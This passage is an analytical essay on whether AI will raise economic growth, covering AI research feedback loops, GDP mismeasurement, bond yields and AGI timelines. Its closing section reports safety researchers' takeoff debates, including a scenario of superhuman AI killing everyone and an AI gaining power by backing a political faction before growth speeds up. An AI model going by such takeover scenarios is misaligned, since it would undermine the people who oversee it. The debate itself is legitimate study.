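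Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI research can speed itself up even if only the narrow abilities improve. They expect narrow acceleration to come first, mostly in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics. It could later spread to broad abilities, for example if an AI optimising benchmark scores discovered a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples.

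A narrow acceleration could also stall. Suppose half of the computation used to train a model goes to a step that AI is good at optimising. Eliminating that computation entirely would only double overall efficiency, and further progress would depend on the other half. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum performance, it can be made at most twice as fast.

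Research in other fields also has to wait for physical tests. Drug trials take years, and a new alloy has to go through fatigue tests before anyone builds a plant to make it. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), as Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, finds a similar bottleneck in research generally, where extra computing power becomes less valuable if human labour doesn't keep pace.

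A useful invention may also raise output less than expected. Dietrich Vollrath, another economist who reviewed Davidson's report, gives the example of AI that makes farmland ten times as productive. Rich countries already have enough food, so farmers might grow the same amount on a tenth of the land. That would be good for forests but might add nothing to GDP. This seems right about food, though the workers and machines no longer needed on farms would presumably produce something else.

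### Clancy and Besiroglu on explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate from 2023, Besiroglu and Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, disagree about how much these obstacles matter once AI can do most or all human tasks. They call growth explosive if it is at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for a decade or more. The usual threshold is 30%. Besiroglu puts the chance of explosive growth at 65%, and Clancy puts it at 10% to 20%.

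Clancy applies the automation model of Aghion, Jones and Jones to research. Each year, every research task needs 1% more hours because ideas get harder to find, but machines also take over 1% of the tasks, which frees 1% of the researchers to help with the rest. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2%.

Growth rises in this model only if automation speeds up a lot or covers everything. If machines took over half of the research tasks in ten years and researchers moved to the other half, growth would rise from 2% to about 3.6%. If machines took over 90%, growth would reach about 18%. In practice it would be somewhat lower, since faster progress would use up the easier ideas sooner.

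Besiroglu thinks automation will speed up that much. Earlier machines replaced small pieces of work, and each required expensive changes elsewhere, while a general AI could take over many tasks at once. He also thinks AI could raise output 10 to 100 times even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. That looks too high. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, the weak-link formula gives a gain of 4 to 16 times, depending on whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. But a 16-fold gain over 20 years would still mean growth of about 15% a year.

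Clancy points out that experiments involve waiting for diseases to progress and rockets to blow up. Besiroglu replies that a company could launch dozens of different rockets at nearly the same time instead of one a year. With a thousand times more thought going into research, scientists could also design much more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations.

Clancy finds these replies speculative. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to hold back growth, and doesn't claim that any single obstacle would prevent explosive growth. Materials would limit one industry, data another and licensing a third. Prices would fall in the industries that escape these bottlenecks, and those industries would shrink as a share of GDP.

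Besiroglu makes a good case that experiments could become much more productive. But running a hundred trials at once produces more answers without producing any of them sooner, and all hundred need funding and staff. His argument is therefore stronger for the second decade after AGI than for the first few years. By the end of the debate, he thought any probability between 25% and 75% was reasonable.

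### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. They multiply three quantities, and the answer is yes if the product is above one:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

They estimate the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition holds if one extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

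The actual gain seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback doesn't yet sustain itself.

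That conclusion is less secure than it looks from the gap between 9% and 15%. Their figure for the return to research assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate, if research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below 9%. The 9% is also an average over a period when AI became useful to researchers mostly towards the end. If the whole gain had come from the last nine points, the gain per point would already be at the 15% threshold. On the other hand, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2% to 4% per point.

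A feedback loop can also matter even if it doesn't sustain itself. At 9% per point, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency would lead to a further gain of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The feedback would therefore more than double the long-run effect of any efficiency gain from another source.

Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies, which have an interest in how it looks and don't publish most of the underlying data.

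| Measure | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | About 8 times, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's own figure |
| Productivity of Anthropic's engineers | About 4 times | Their own estimate |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models | 100 times in six months | OpenAI's own figure |
| Productivity of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | Their own estimate, in METR's survey |
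| Speed of model improvement at Anthropic | About 2 times | METR, with access to Anthropic's data |

These figures cover different periods and groups, but the gains mostly get smaller the closer a measure is to finished AI models. Eight times as much code doesn't make a model improve eight times as fast, partly because people have to check the code. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI's hundredfold rise is in how much computing its researchers use, not in what they get from it.

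Claude may be improving at more than writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares how well the company's models and human researchers choose the next step in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. This is again Anthropic's own test, and choosing the next step is easier than running a whole project.

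A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly train a released model. If AI researchers need a fixed amount of computing power to test each idea, adding more researchers won't help much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), but their results were inconclusive. Training data could also run short.

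Whitfill and Cunningham don't consider the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. In a note for METR (2026), they write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. Their calculation is compatible with this view because it describes the feedback up to now and doesn't predict how strong it will become.

### What a software-only acceleration would do to GDP

If AI research speeds up sharply but robots, laboratories and factories improve no faster than before, AI could soon do all cognitive work but little physical work. In the model by Charles Jones and Tonetti, this would eventually make the economy about 19% larger if displaced workers did no other work, or about 48% larger if they all moved into the remaining jobs. Faster AI research would bring this gain sooner but hardly increase it.

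The table shows the average number of percentage points AI would add to annual growth over the first five years. It uses the same adoption model as Cunningham's essay, with a half-life of either 20 or 5 years.

| Time until AI can do all cognitive work | 19% gain, slow adoption | 19% gain, fast adoption | 48% gain, slow adoption | 48% gain, fast adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
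| 5 years | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| None | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

Doubling the speed of AI progress, so that it takes five years instead of ten, adds 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points to growth. Cutting the adoption half-life from 20 years to 5 makes a bigger difference in every row. With slow adoption, even an AI that mastered all cognitive work overnight would raise growth from 2% to about 3.5% at most. For anyone who accepts the short timelines, the estimates in the top right of the table are probably too pessimistic about timing. Those in the bottom right are too optimistic about how easily workers could change occupations, for example from accountant to electrician.

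AI would also speed up other research, though less than it sped up AI research. Suppose thinking is half of the work in ordinary research and AI makes it practically unlimited, while experiments go on as before. If the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments is one half and no researchers move to other work, total research effort would double. By Bloom's estimate, TFP would then be about 4.4% higher after five years than without the extra research effort. That adds almost 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth if everyone can use each new idea immediately, but about 0.1 if the ideas spread with a 20-year half-life.

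Korinek and colleagues find an even smaller effect. In their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. They assume that research spending is a fixed share of GDP and that AI helps research only by making the economy richer, so a 32% rise in GDP means 32% more research. They also leave out the possibility that new ideas lead to more automation. They think the result is probably a lower bound. That seems right, because AI could help scientists directly long before it made the country much richer.

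Even if a software-only acceleration were very fast by the AI industry's standards, economic growth could stay at 2.5% to 4% a year for the first five years, unless firms adopted AI much faster than they have adopted other technologies. Growth could rise well above that once better software led to robots that could do physical work and run experiments cheaply. Factories would still have to build the robots, which could take most of a decade even if production doubled every year.

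## What GDP leaves out

AI might also change people's lives a great deal without changing the growth figures much, because GDP omits many things that make people better off. Statisticians value a product at the price buyers pay, so they mostly record nothing for products that are free or things people do for themselves.

Cunningham gives the example of someone who repairs a garage door with a chatbot's help instead of paying a repairer $300. The owner has a working door and keeps the money, but GDP is $300 lower than it would have been if the repairer does no other paid work in that time. If the repairer instead fixes a neighbour's door for the same price, and that door would otherwise have stayed broken, GDP is unchanged and one more door works. Do-it-yourself repairs can therefore bring a gain that GDP doesn't count, but they lower GDP only if people do less paid work overall.

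Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect more cases like this as AI takes over scheduling, customer support and paperwork. Recorded output could fall for a while even though people are better off. Public services have a similar problem because statisticians often value them at what they cost to provide. If AI helped a school teach its pupils twice as much on the same budget, the school's recorded output might not change.

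The value of a free product is hard to measure. Brynjolfsson (2025) notes that people took 80 billion photos in 2000, when each cost about 50 cents, and 1.6 trillion in 2021, when they cost nothing. At the old price, the 2021 photos would be worth $800 billion. But people wouldn't pay 50 cents for many of the photos they take for free, so the true gain is much smaller, though well above zero.

### How statisticians treat better and cheaper products

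To calculate real GDP, statisticians remove price changes from spending, which requires comparing products of the same quality. If a chatbot still costs $20 a month but becomes twice as good, they should ideally record that its price has halved and that people are buying twice as much. They can do this reasonably well for cars, whose features are easy to list and change slowly, but Coyle and Poquiz point out that AI services improve rapidly and in ways that are hard to observe.

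Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. They update the shares regularly, a method called chain weighting, so that a product that has become very cheap doesn't keep the large weight it had when it was expensive. The US uses a chained Fisher index. To compute it, statisticians calculate growth once at the earlier period's prices and once at the later period's, multiply the two growth factors and take the square root.

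AI prices fall so fast that even this method gives odd results. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, tracked the cheapest model available at each level of benchmark performance. After adjusting for longer answers, they estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94% a year, or about 16-fold. Suppose AI services are 1% of spending in both years, their price falls 16-fold, and nothing else changes. Total output then grows by 15% at last year's prices but only 0.9% at this year's, and the Fisher index gives 7.7%. If statisticians updated the weights every quarter, they would get 3%.

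This problem is still hypothetical, because the US has no official price index for AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP, explain in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the agency has no product category for AI alone. Its tables list three types of powered woodworking saw blade separately but group AI software with other software. Collecting new data would take many years. The 2025 edition of the international accounting rules lists AI as a distinct type of software, which should help agencies count investment in AI but won't put a value on its free use.

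Price indexes also miss the gain from a new product's arrival, because they compare prices in two periods and a product can enter only once it has two prices. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that the official American price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones. Their own AI index has the same gap, since it includes a new level of performance only a month after that level first appears.

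### What chatbots are worth to their users

Coyle and Poquiz cite figures showing that only about 4% of ChatGPT's weekly users were paying for the standard subscription in May 2025. Economists measure users' gain as consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and its price. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate the US surplus from generative AI at $97 billion for 2024, compared with US revenues of about $7 billion.

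People in an online survey said whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a sum of money, which varied. The average user valued a month's access at $98. Collis presented a calculation that multiplied this by 82.3 million users and 12 months, giving $97 billion a year. But 44% of users would have given up the tools for a month for $1, and only 12% would have refused $400.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, repeated the exercise with about 1,900 users in March 2026. The average value had risen to $124.50 a month and the total to $172 billion a year, but the median was about $11 a month. The total therefore depends on a minority of users with very high valuations. Estimated from the mean and median, about 70% of the total comes from value above $100 a month.

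The researchers capped valuations at $500, and 12% of users refused even that amount, so the total is too low. But people may answer differently when they don't have to give anything up. Almost half of the users also used AI for work. If a chatbot helps someone do her job, part of its value to her is already in GDP through what her employer sells.

Nguyen's latest update to *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. Value per user fell slightly after March, so growth since then came entirely from new users.

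### Whether the missing value is large enough

Suppose true growth were 10% a year and recorded growth 2.5%. In the US, whose GDP is about $30 trillion, about $2.25 trillion of new value would go unrecorded in the first year, with more added every year after that. After ten years, true output would be about twice recorded output. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* suggests that unmeasured output could become the majority of economic activity. For that to happen within a decade, true growth would have to exceed recorded growth by about 7.5 percentage points a year.

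Chatbots are nowhere near filling such a gap. Only the yearly increase in consumer surplus adds to growth, and in the year to July 2026 that increase was $67 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP. To fill the gap, it would have to be about 34 times larger. Every American aged 18 to 64 would need to gain roughly $900 a month in unrecorded value, then at least another $900 a month the following year. The survey couldn't detect gains of that size, because its highest offer was $500. But half of users would currently give up their chatbots for about $11 a month, so such gains are clearly not happening yet.

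Statisticians also miss some ordinary production. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that US growth over the past year was about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported. Nvidia designs chips in the US, has them made abroad and sells them there to companies that build servers. Suppose an American firm imports a server for $50,000, of which $30,000 pays for Nvidia's contribution. Statisticians subtract the full $50,000 as an import but don't record the $30,000 as an export.

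Goldman Sachs estimated that AI infrastructure had raised "true GDP" by $160 billion since 2022 (Fortune, 2025). Official figures included only $45 billion of this, according to the Business Insider article *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*. Spread over almost three years, the missing $115 billion would add a little over 0.1 percentage points to annual GDP growth.

| What GDP omits | Points of US growth missed per year | Source |
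|---|---|---|
| Rise in chatbots' value to users, to July 2026 | 0.2 | Nguyen |
| Nvidia's design work | 0.3 | Epoch AI |
| AI infrastructure since 2022 | 0.1 | Business Insider |
| Better AI services, upper bound | 2 (in 2024) and 4 (in 2025) | Korinek and McKelvey |
| Needed to hide 10% growth | 7.5 | |

The fourth row assumes that every improvement in AI services passes straight into the economy's final output, which is very unlikely because businesses buy much of this AI to make other things. A law firm whose chatbot becomes 16 times better value doesn't sell 16 times as many contracts. The bound may be too high anyway. With continuously updated weights, Korinek and McKelvey's figures for the AI sector's size and growth would give only about 0.8 and 1.9 points. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that the error is yet large enough to matter much for headline growth.

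The other three rows add up to about half a percentage point, allowing for some overlap between the two AI hardware estimates. Growth recorded at 2.5% might therefore be about 3%. An error that size could hide the whole boost that Cowen expects from AI, but hiding 10% growth would take an error about fifteen times as large.

Epoch AI calculates that the Nvidia gap would grow to almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028 if the company's profits kept growing at their current pace, though it would stop affecting growth once Nvidia's share of the economy levelled off. If public services valued at cost made up 15% of GDP and AI improved them by 10% a year, statisticians would miss another 1.5 points of annual growth.

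Korinek and McKelvey also argue that earlier technologies are a poor guide to how large the error could become. People had only so much time to use free maps and search engines, which limited how much of their value statisticians could miss. AI that replaces workers wouldn't have that limit. But they expect that the price of such AI would be set by comparison with wages and might stop falling, so more of its output would show up in GDP.

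Most of the physical output of full AGI, such as houses built by robots, would have a price and so would count toward GDP. The main exception is housework, because statisticians would count the purchase of a household robot but not the meals it cooked. An error of two or three percentage points a year in measured growth therefore seems possible around 2030, which could make 5% growth look ordinary. Growth of 30% could stay hidden only if most of the new output were free or consisted of improvements that nobody priced.

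### How growth could look ordinary even with perfect statistics

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of concerts grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as they otherwise would, plus music, so they are better off. But GDP growth falls towards 1%, because spending shifts from food to the slow-growing concerts, as in Baumol's cost disease.

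In a more extreme example, every product eventually becomes free and unlimited. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* almost are already, but people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell shows that total growth can then stay constant forever even though the output of each product explodes. AI could therefore produce a huge number of inventions without raising the growth rate, because each new product would become a weak link.

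Surveys like Brynjolfsson's can't fix this, because people's tastes differ and the proportions in which they spend their income change as they get richer. If neither were true, the surveys could correct for the arrival of new products. As it is, real GDP depends on the order in which inventions arrive as well as on what people end up with. If the string quartets later disappeared, people would have only food, in the same amount as if the quartets had never existed, but measured GDP would be lower.

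This is a real possibility, but growth would stay near its trend only if spending shifted dramatically. If AI raised the output of existing products by 30% a year while the output of newer ones grew by 1% a year, about 95% of spending would have to go to the newer ones for total growth to be 2.5%. Until spending had shifted that far, growth would be much faster. AGI would also presumably speed up production of the newer products. Trammell accepts that if robots could do everything 100 times faster, they could produce a thousand years' worth of inventions and new products in ten years.

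His own forecast is extremely uncertain. If machines automate everything, he considers growth millions of times faster than today's a natural central case, partly because some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, but he also thinks growth could end up slower than it is now. Overall, he sees about an even chance that growth will peak at no more than ten times its current rate, a range that includes both 2% and 20% a year.

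## What growth figures and financial markets reveal about AGI's date

Ordinary growth and current interest rates both count against AGI being nearly certain within a few years, but they are much weaker evidence against a fair chance of it within ten. The argument from growth assumes that AGI would push growth far above its trend, so ordinary growth today suggests that AGI is still a long way off. Some people make a similar argument from interest rates, since investors who expected an economic explosion would presumably be acting on it already.

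### American growth in 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.5% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.2% in the second, according to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate* (2026). The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, then raised this to 4.3% on 25 November, as Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports. Economists had expected a revision to 3.6%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

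Over the three quarters, growth averaged 3.0% a year, a little above trend. An annual rate of 4.3% means the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months, and the US has had several quarters as strong in the past decade. The figure may change again on 23 December. The upward revision to investment came mainly from software, after statisticians updated their software prices, which are among the hardest to measure.

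Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better guide to AI's effect than GDP, which also rises when people work longer hours. US productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics published these figures before GDP was revised upward, and the revision will probably raise the year-on-year figure from 2.1% to about 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

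The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the extra 0.7 percentage points, because the faster period began about three years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Productivity growth also slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026). Over the same period, AI improved and more firms started using it.

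The Bureau publishes official TFP figures only once a year, so this estimate of TFP growth in 2026 is rough. Hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year to the third quarter. If capital grew by 3%, the increase in capital per hour accounts for about 0.9 points of the 2.1% rise in productivity. That leaves TFP growth of about 1.2%, which is decent but ordinary.

Workers' share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Models of full AGI predict that this share will fall towards zero. But it has been falling gradually since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause of the decline.

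### How much AI adds to growth now

Michael Pearce, chief US economist at Oxford Economics, said third-quarter growth reflected "the continuation of the rampant AI boom" along with improvement elsewhere. He expects growth next year to rely increasingly on investment in AI, defence and inventories, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026).

Spending on AI can boom without adding much to GDP. If a company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer spending, investment and exports together added about 3.8 percentage points to growth, but GDP grew by only 2.2%, mostly because imports subtracted around 1.5 points. These figures cover all goods, not just those for data centres, but they show why counting investment alone is misleading.

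Goldman Sachs estimated that AI infrastructure added $45 billion to official GDP in almost three years from 2022, or only about 0.05 percentage points a year. Companies have built data centres much faster since then. If American spending on them rose by $300 billion in a year, or 1% of GDP, and two-thirds of the increase paid for imported equipment, data centres would add about 0.3 points to growth. They would add that much again the next year only if spending rose by another $300 billion. If spending stayed at the new level, they would add nothing further to growth, apart from any growth that came from using them.

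The gain from *using* AI is harder to find. The information industry, which includes software, cloud computing, telecoms and film, added 0.52 percentage points to growth in the second quarter, but that figure includes much besides AI and excludes AI's effect on other industries. Productivity data give a rough upper limit on the gain. Productivity grew by 2.1% over the past year, 0.6 points faster than the 2007 to 2019 average. If AI caused the whole difference, it would already be adding about as much as Cowen expects. But most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity, so a few tenths of a point seems more likely.

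AI companies' revenue is also small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish audited accounts, but press reports of their annualised revenue in 2026 add up to roughly half of 1% of US GDP. Their contribution to GDP is smaller, because statisticians subtract what the companies pay other firms for inputs such as computing power and electricity. Annualised revenue is also a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds what the companies earned over the past year because their revenue is growing.

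### Why expecting AGI should raise interest rates

Growth figures describe the recent past, while the price of a 30-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should therefore rise well before AGI arrives.

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save and good reason to borrow. If most people expected this, lenders would be scarce and interest rates would rise. Rates would also rise if people expected AI to kill everyone, because they would have little reason to save.

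Economists usually express this with the Ramsey rule, here with an extra term for extinction:

real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + δ

ρ is impatience, or how strongly people prefer having something now to having it later. g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them. δ is the yearly chance that everyone dies.

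If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, 2% annual growth gives a real interest rate of 3%. Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth would raise the rate to 3.5%, and 30% growth would raise it to 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 8%.

Chow and his co-authors also checked whether interest rates follow expected growth. Using inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates tended to precede higher GDP growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation, and that the data points overlap. They found similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

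In their original post, from January 2023, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds was about 1.5% then and about 2.5% at the end of 2025. Even the later figure is roughly what the equation gives for ordinary growth.

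### How large a chance of AGI bond yields could hide

The equation treats future growth as certain, but investors are more likely to think in odds. In a model by Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, AI may at some point cause either "doom", in which everyone dies, or "bliss", in which people are so rich that money no longer matters. A bond that matures after either event is worthless to its owner. If *p* is the chance that one of them happens before the bond matures, the extra yield that investors need is:

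extra yield = −ln(1 − p) / years to maturity

| Chance of doom or bliss before the bond matures | Extra yield on a 10-year bond | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

A one-in-five chance of AI bringing doom or bliss within 30 years would add only 0.7 percentage points to the yield on a 30-year bond. Yields move by that much for many reasons, including government borrowing and central bank policy, so nobody could isolate AI's effect. The yield rose by one point between January 2023 and the end of 2025. If AI had caused the whole rise, and investors had seen almost no chance of doom or bliss within 30 years at the start, they would have put the chance at about 26% by the end. Ordinary causes such as borrowing and central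 bank policy seem likelier to explain the rise.

Ten-year bonds are more informative about short timelines. Their real yield was about 2% at the end of 2025, and a 50% chance of catastrophe or extreme abundance from AI within ten years would have added almost seven percentage points. So investors don't put the chance anywhere near 50%, but bond yields can't show whether they put it at 2% or 10%.

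Milder outcomes would affect interest rates even less. If investors expected AGI to raise growth to 4% or 5%, as in Moll and Imas's baseline, real interest rates should rise by only two or three percentage points when γ is 1, and by less if investors thought such growth merely possible.

### Doubts about the interest rate argument

Markets are usually good at gathering information because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by correcting it. This may not work for AGI. Suppose an investor is sure that AGI will arrive in 15 years and bets that interest rates will rise. The bet could lose money for years before other investors agree. If they agree only when AGI is about to arrive, the profit will come when everyone is either dead or so rich that extra money hardly matters. It would be more sensible to save less and take time off work now, but one person doing that doesn't move the market.

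A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, a companion to the original post, similarly argued that funds pay analysts to compare companies, not to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. Another reader, commenting on *AGI and the EMH*, doubted that traders had any probability of transformative AI in mind. This objection was strong in 2023 but is weaker now that AI is one of the main things investors talk about. Still, talking about AI companies' profits is not the same as forecasting economic growth of 30%.

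Another problem is that expecting growth doesn't always make people want to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI just produced more of what people already buy, an extra dollar would be worth less to them later. But if it produced a treatment that added twenty healthy years to their lives, they might save more to afford it.

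Unequal gains could also keep rates low. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which people differ and AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%. The simple equation with γ at 1 would raise the real interest rate by nine points. In Maresca's model, the rate on safe assets instead falls to near zero, while the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). A result like this could arise if workers who fear losing their wages buy safe bonds even at very low yields. The result depends on the model, but it shows that rates can be low even when people expect a boom.

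Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 15 AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. US government bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around the releases and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Yields should have risen if the new models had made investors expect faster growth. In their model, the fall means that an average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, lowered their growth expectations, or did some of both.

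Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take AI's effect on growth seriously but have become more pessimistic about its direction. This conclusion is shaky because it rests on only 15 releases. Three of them came in November and early December 2023, and ten-year yields fell by about a percentage point in the last two months of that year as investors began to expect cuts in interest rates. Those three releases could account for much of the average decline. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could produce their results and found that the declines in yields on longer bonds were statistically significant, but the test assumes that the release dates were as good as random.

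Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that bond investors have become more convinced with each new model that explosive growth is near.

### What AI share prices imply

AI companies' share prices have risen enormously, which might seem to contradict the bond market. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists what investors should expect if AGI were coming: companies that own AGI or sell what it needs become more valuable, and companies that it can replace become less valuable. On that account, a boom in AI shares is at least one of the expected signs.

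A company can become very valuable without the economy growing any faster. At a return of 5% a year, $10 trillion of extra share value requires $500 billion of extra yearly profit. That is about 1.7% of US GDP, and a smaller share of the world economy, where AI companies sell. Some of this profit could come from replacing workers with slightly cheaper machines, which Andrews and Farboodi mention as a reason AI shares might rise while growth stays low. The rest could come from customers switching from other products.

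Share prices in general are even harder to interpret. In the simplest model:

share price = next year's profit / (required return − growth of profits)

If a company will earn $5 a share next year, and investors require a 7% return and expect profits to grow by 2% a year, a share is worth $100. If AI raises expected growth to 3% and γ is 1, interest rates and the required return also rise by a percentage point, so the share is still worth $100. If γ is 2, the required return rises to 9% and the share falls to $83. An expected boom can therefore lower share prices, as Chow et al. also argue. They add that fear of extinction would lower share prices too.

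High prices for AI shares show that investors expect AI companies to earn a lot more than they do now. That expectation fits Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth as well as it fits full AGI.

### Whether growth would speed up before AGI

All this assumes that the approach of AGI would have visible economic effects. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether it would. They call AI's rise from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one its "takeoff".

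Paul Christiano, who used to work at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 to define a slow takeoff by economic growth. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, he predicted "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first year in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. He also expected output to double over eight years, at 9% a year, before it doubled in two. He reasoned that companies would build and use very powerful AI before they built incredibly powerful AI.

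Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, wrote in 2021 that in his main scenario "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thought weaker AI would run into the same rules and bureaucracy that hold back everything else. If governments cared that much about doubling GDP, he argued, they could already open their borders and let people build houses. He expected the AI that killed everyone to be a research prototype, too new to have been sold widely.

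In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), by contrast, Kokotajlo called world GDP "overrated" for both purposes. He argued that faster growth would be a delayed effect of better AI, and compared forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from the earth's temperature.

He was mainly worried about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be useless for most jobs, but it could still be the power behind a political faction. He noted that Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, and that European empires controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, while world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. He admits that conquest is a loose analogy for AI, and he did not claim that the point of no return would definitely come before faster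 growth. But his simpler point about the delay in growth applies whether or not AGI is dangerous.

The difference between Christiano and Yudkowsky can be a matter of how fast AI output grows. In what appears to be his comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano considers AI that can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose AI output starts at 0.5% of human output, and human output grows by 2% a year. The table shows total growth.

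| Year | AI output triples every year | AI output grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 24% | 150% |
| 5 | 56% | 298% |
| 6 | 106% | 374% |

In the first case, output more than doubles over the four years before its first one-year doubling, so Christiano's prediction holds. In the second, output has grown only 68% from its starting level when the one-year doubling begins. The commenter had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly because of cases close to this boundary. He expected weak links to make growth slower than in this simple sum.

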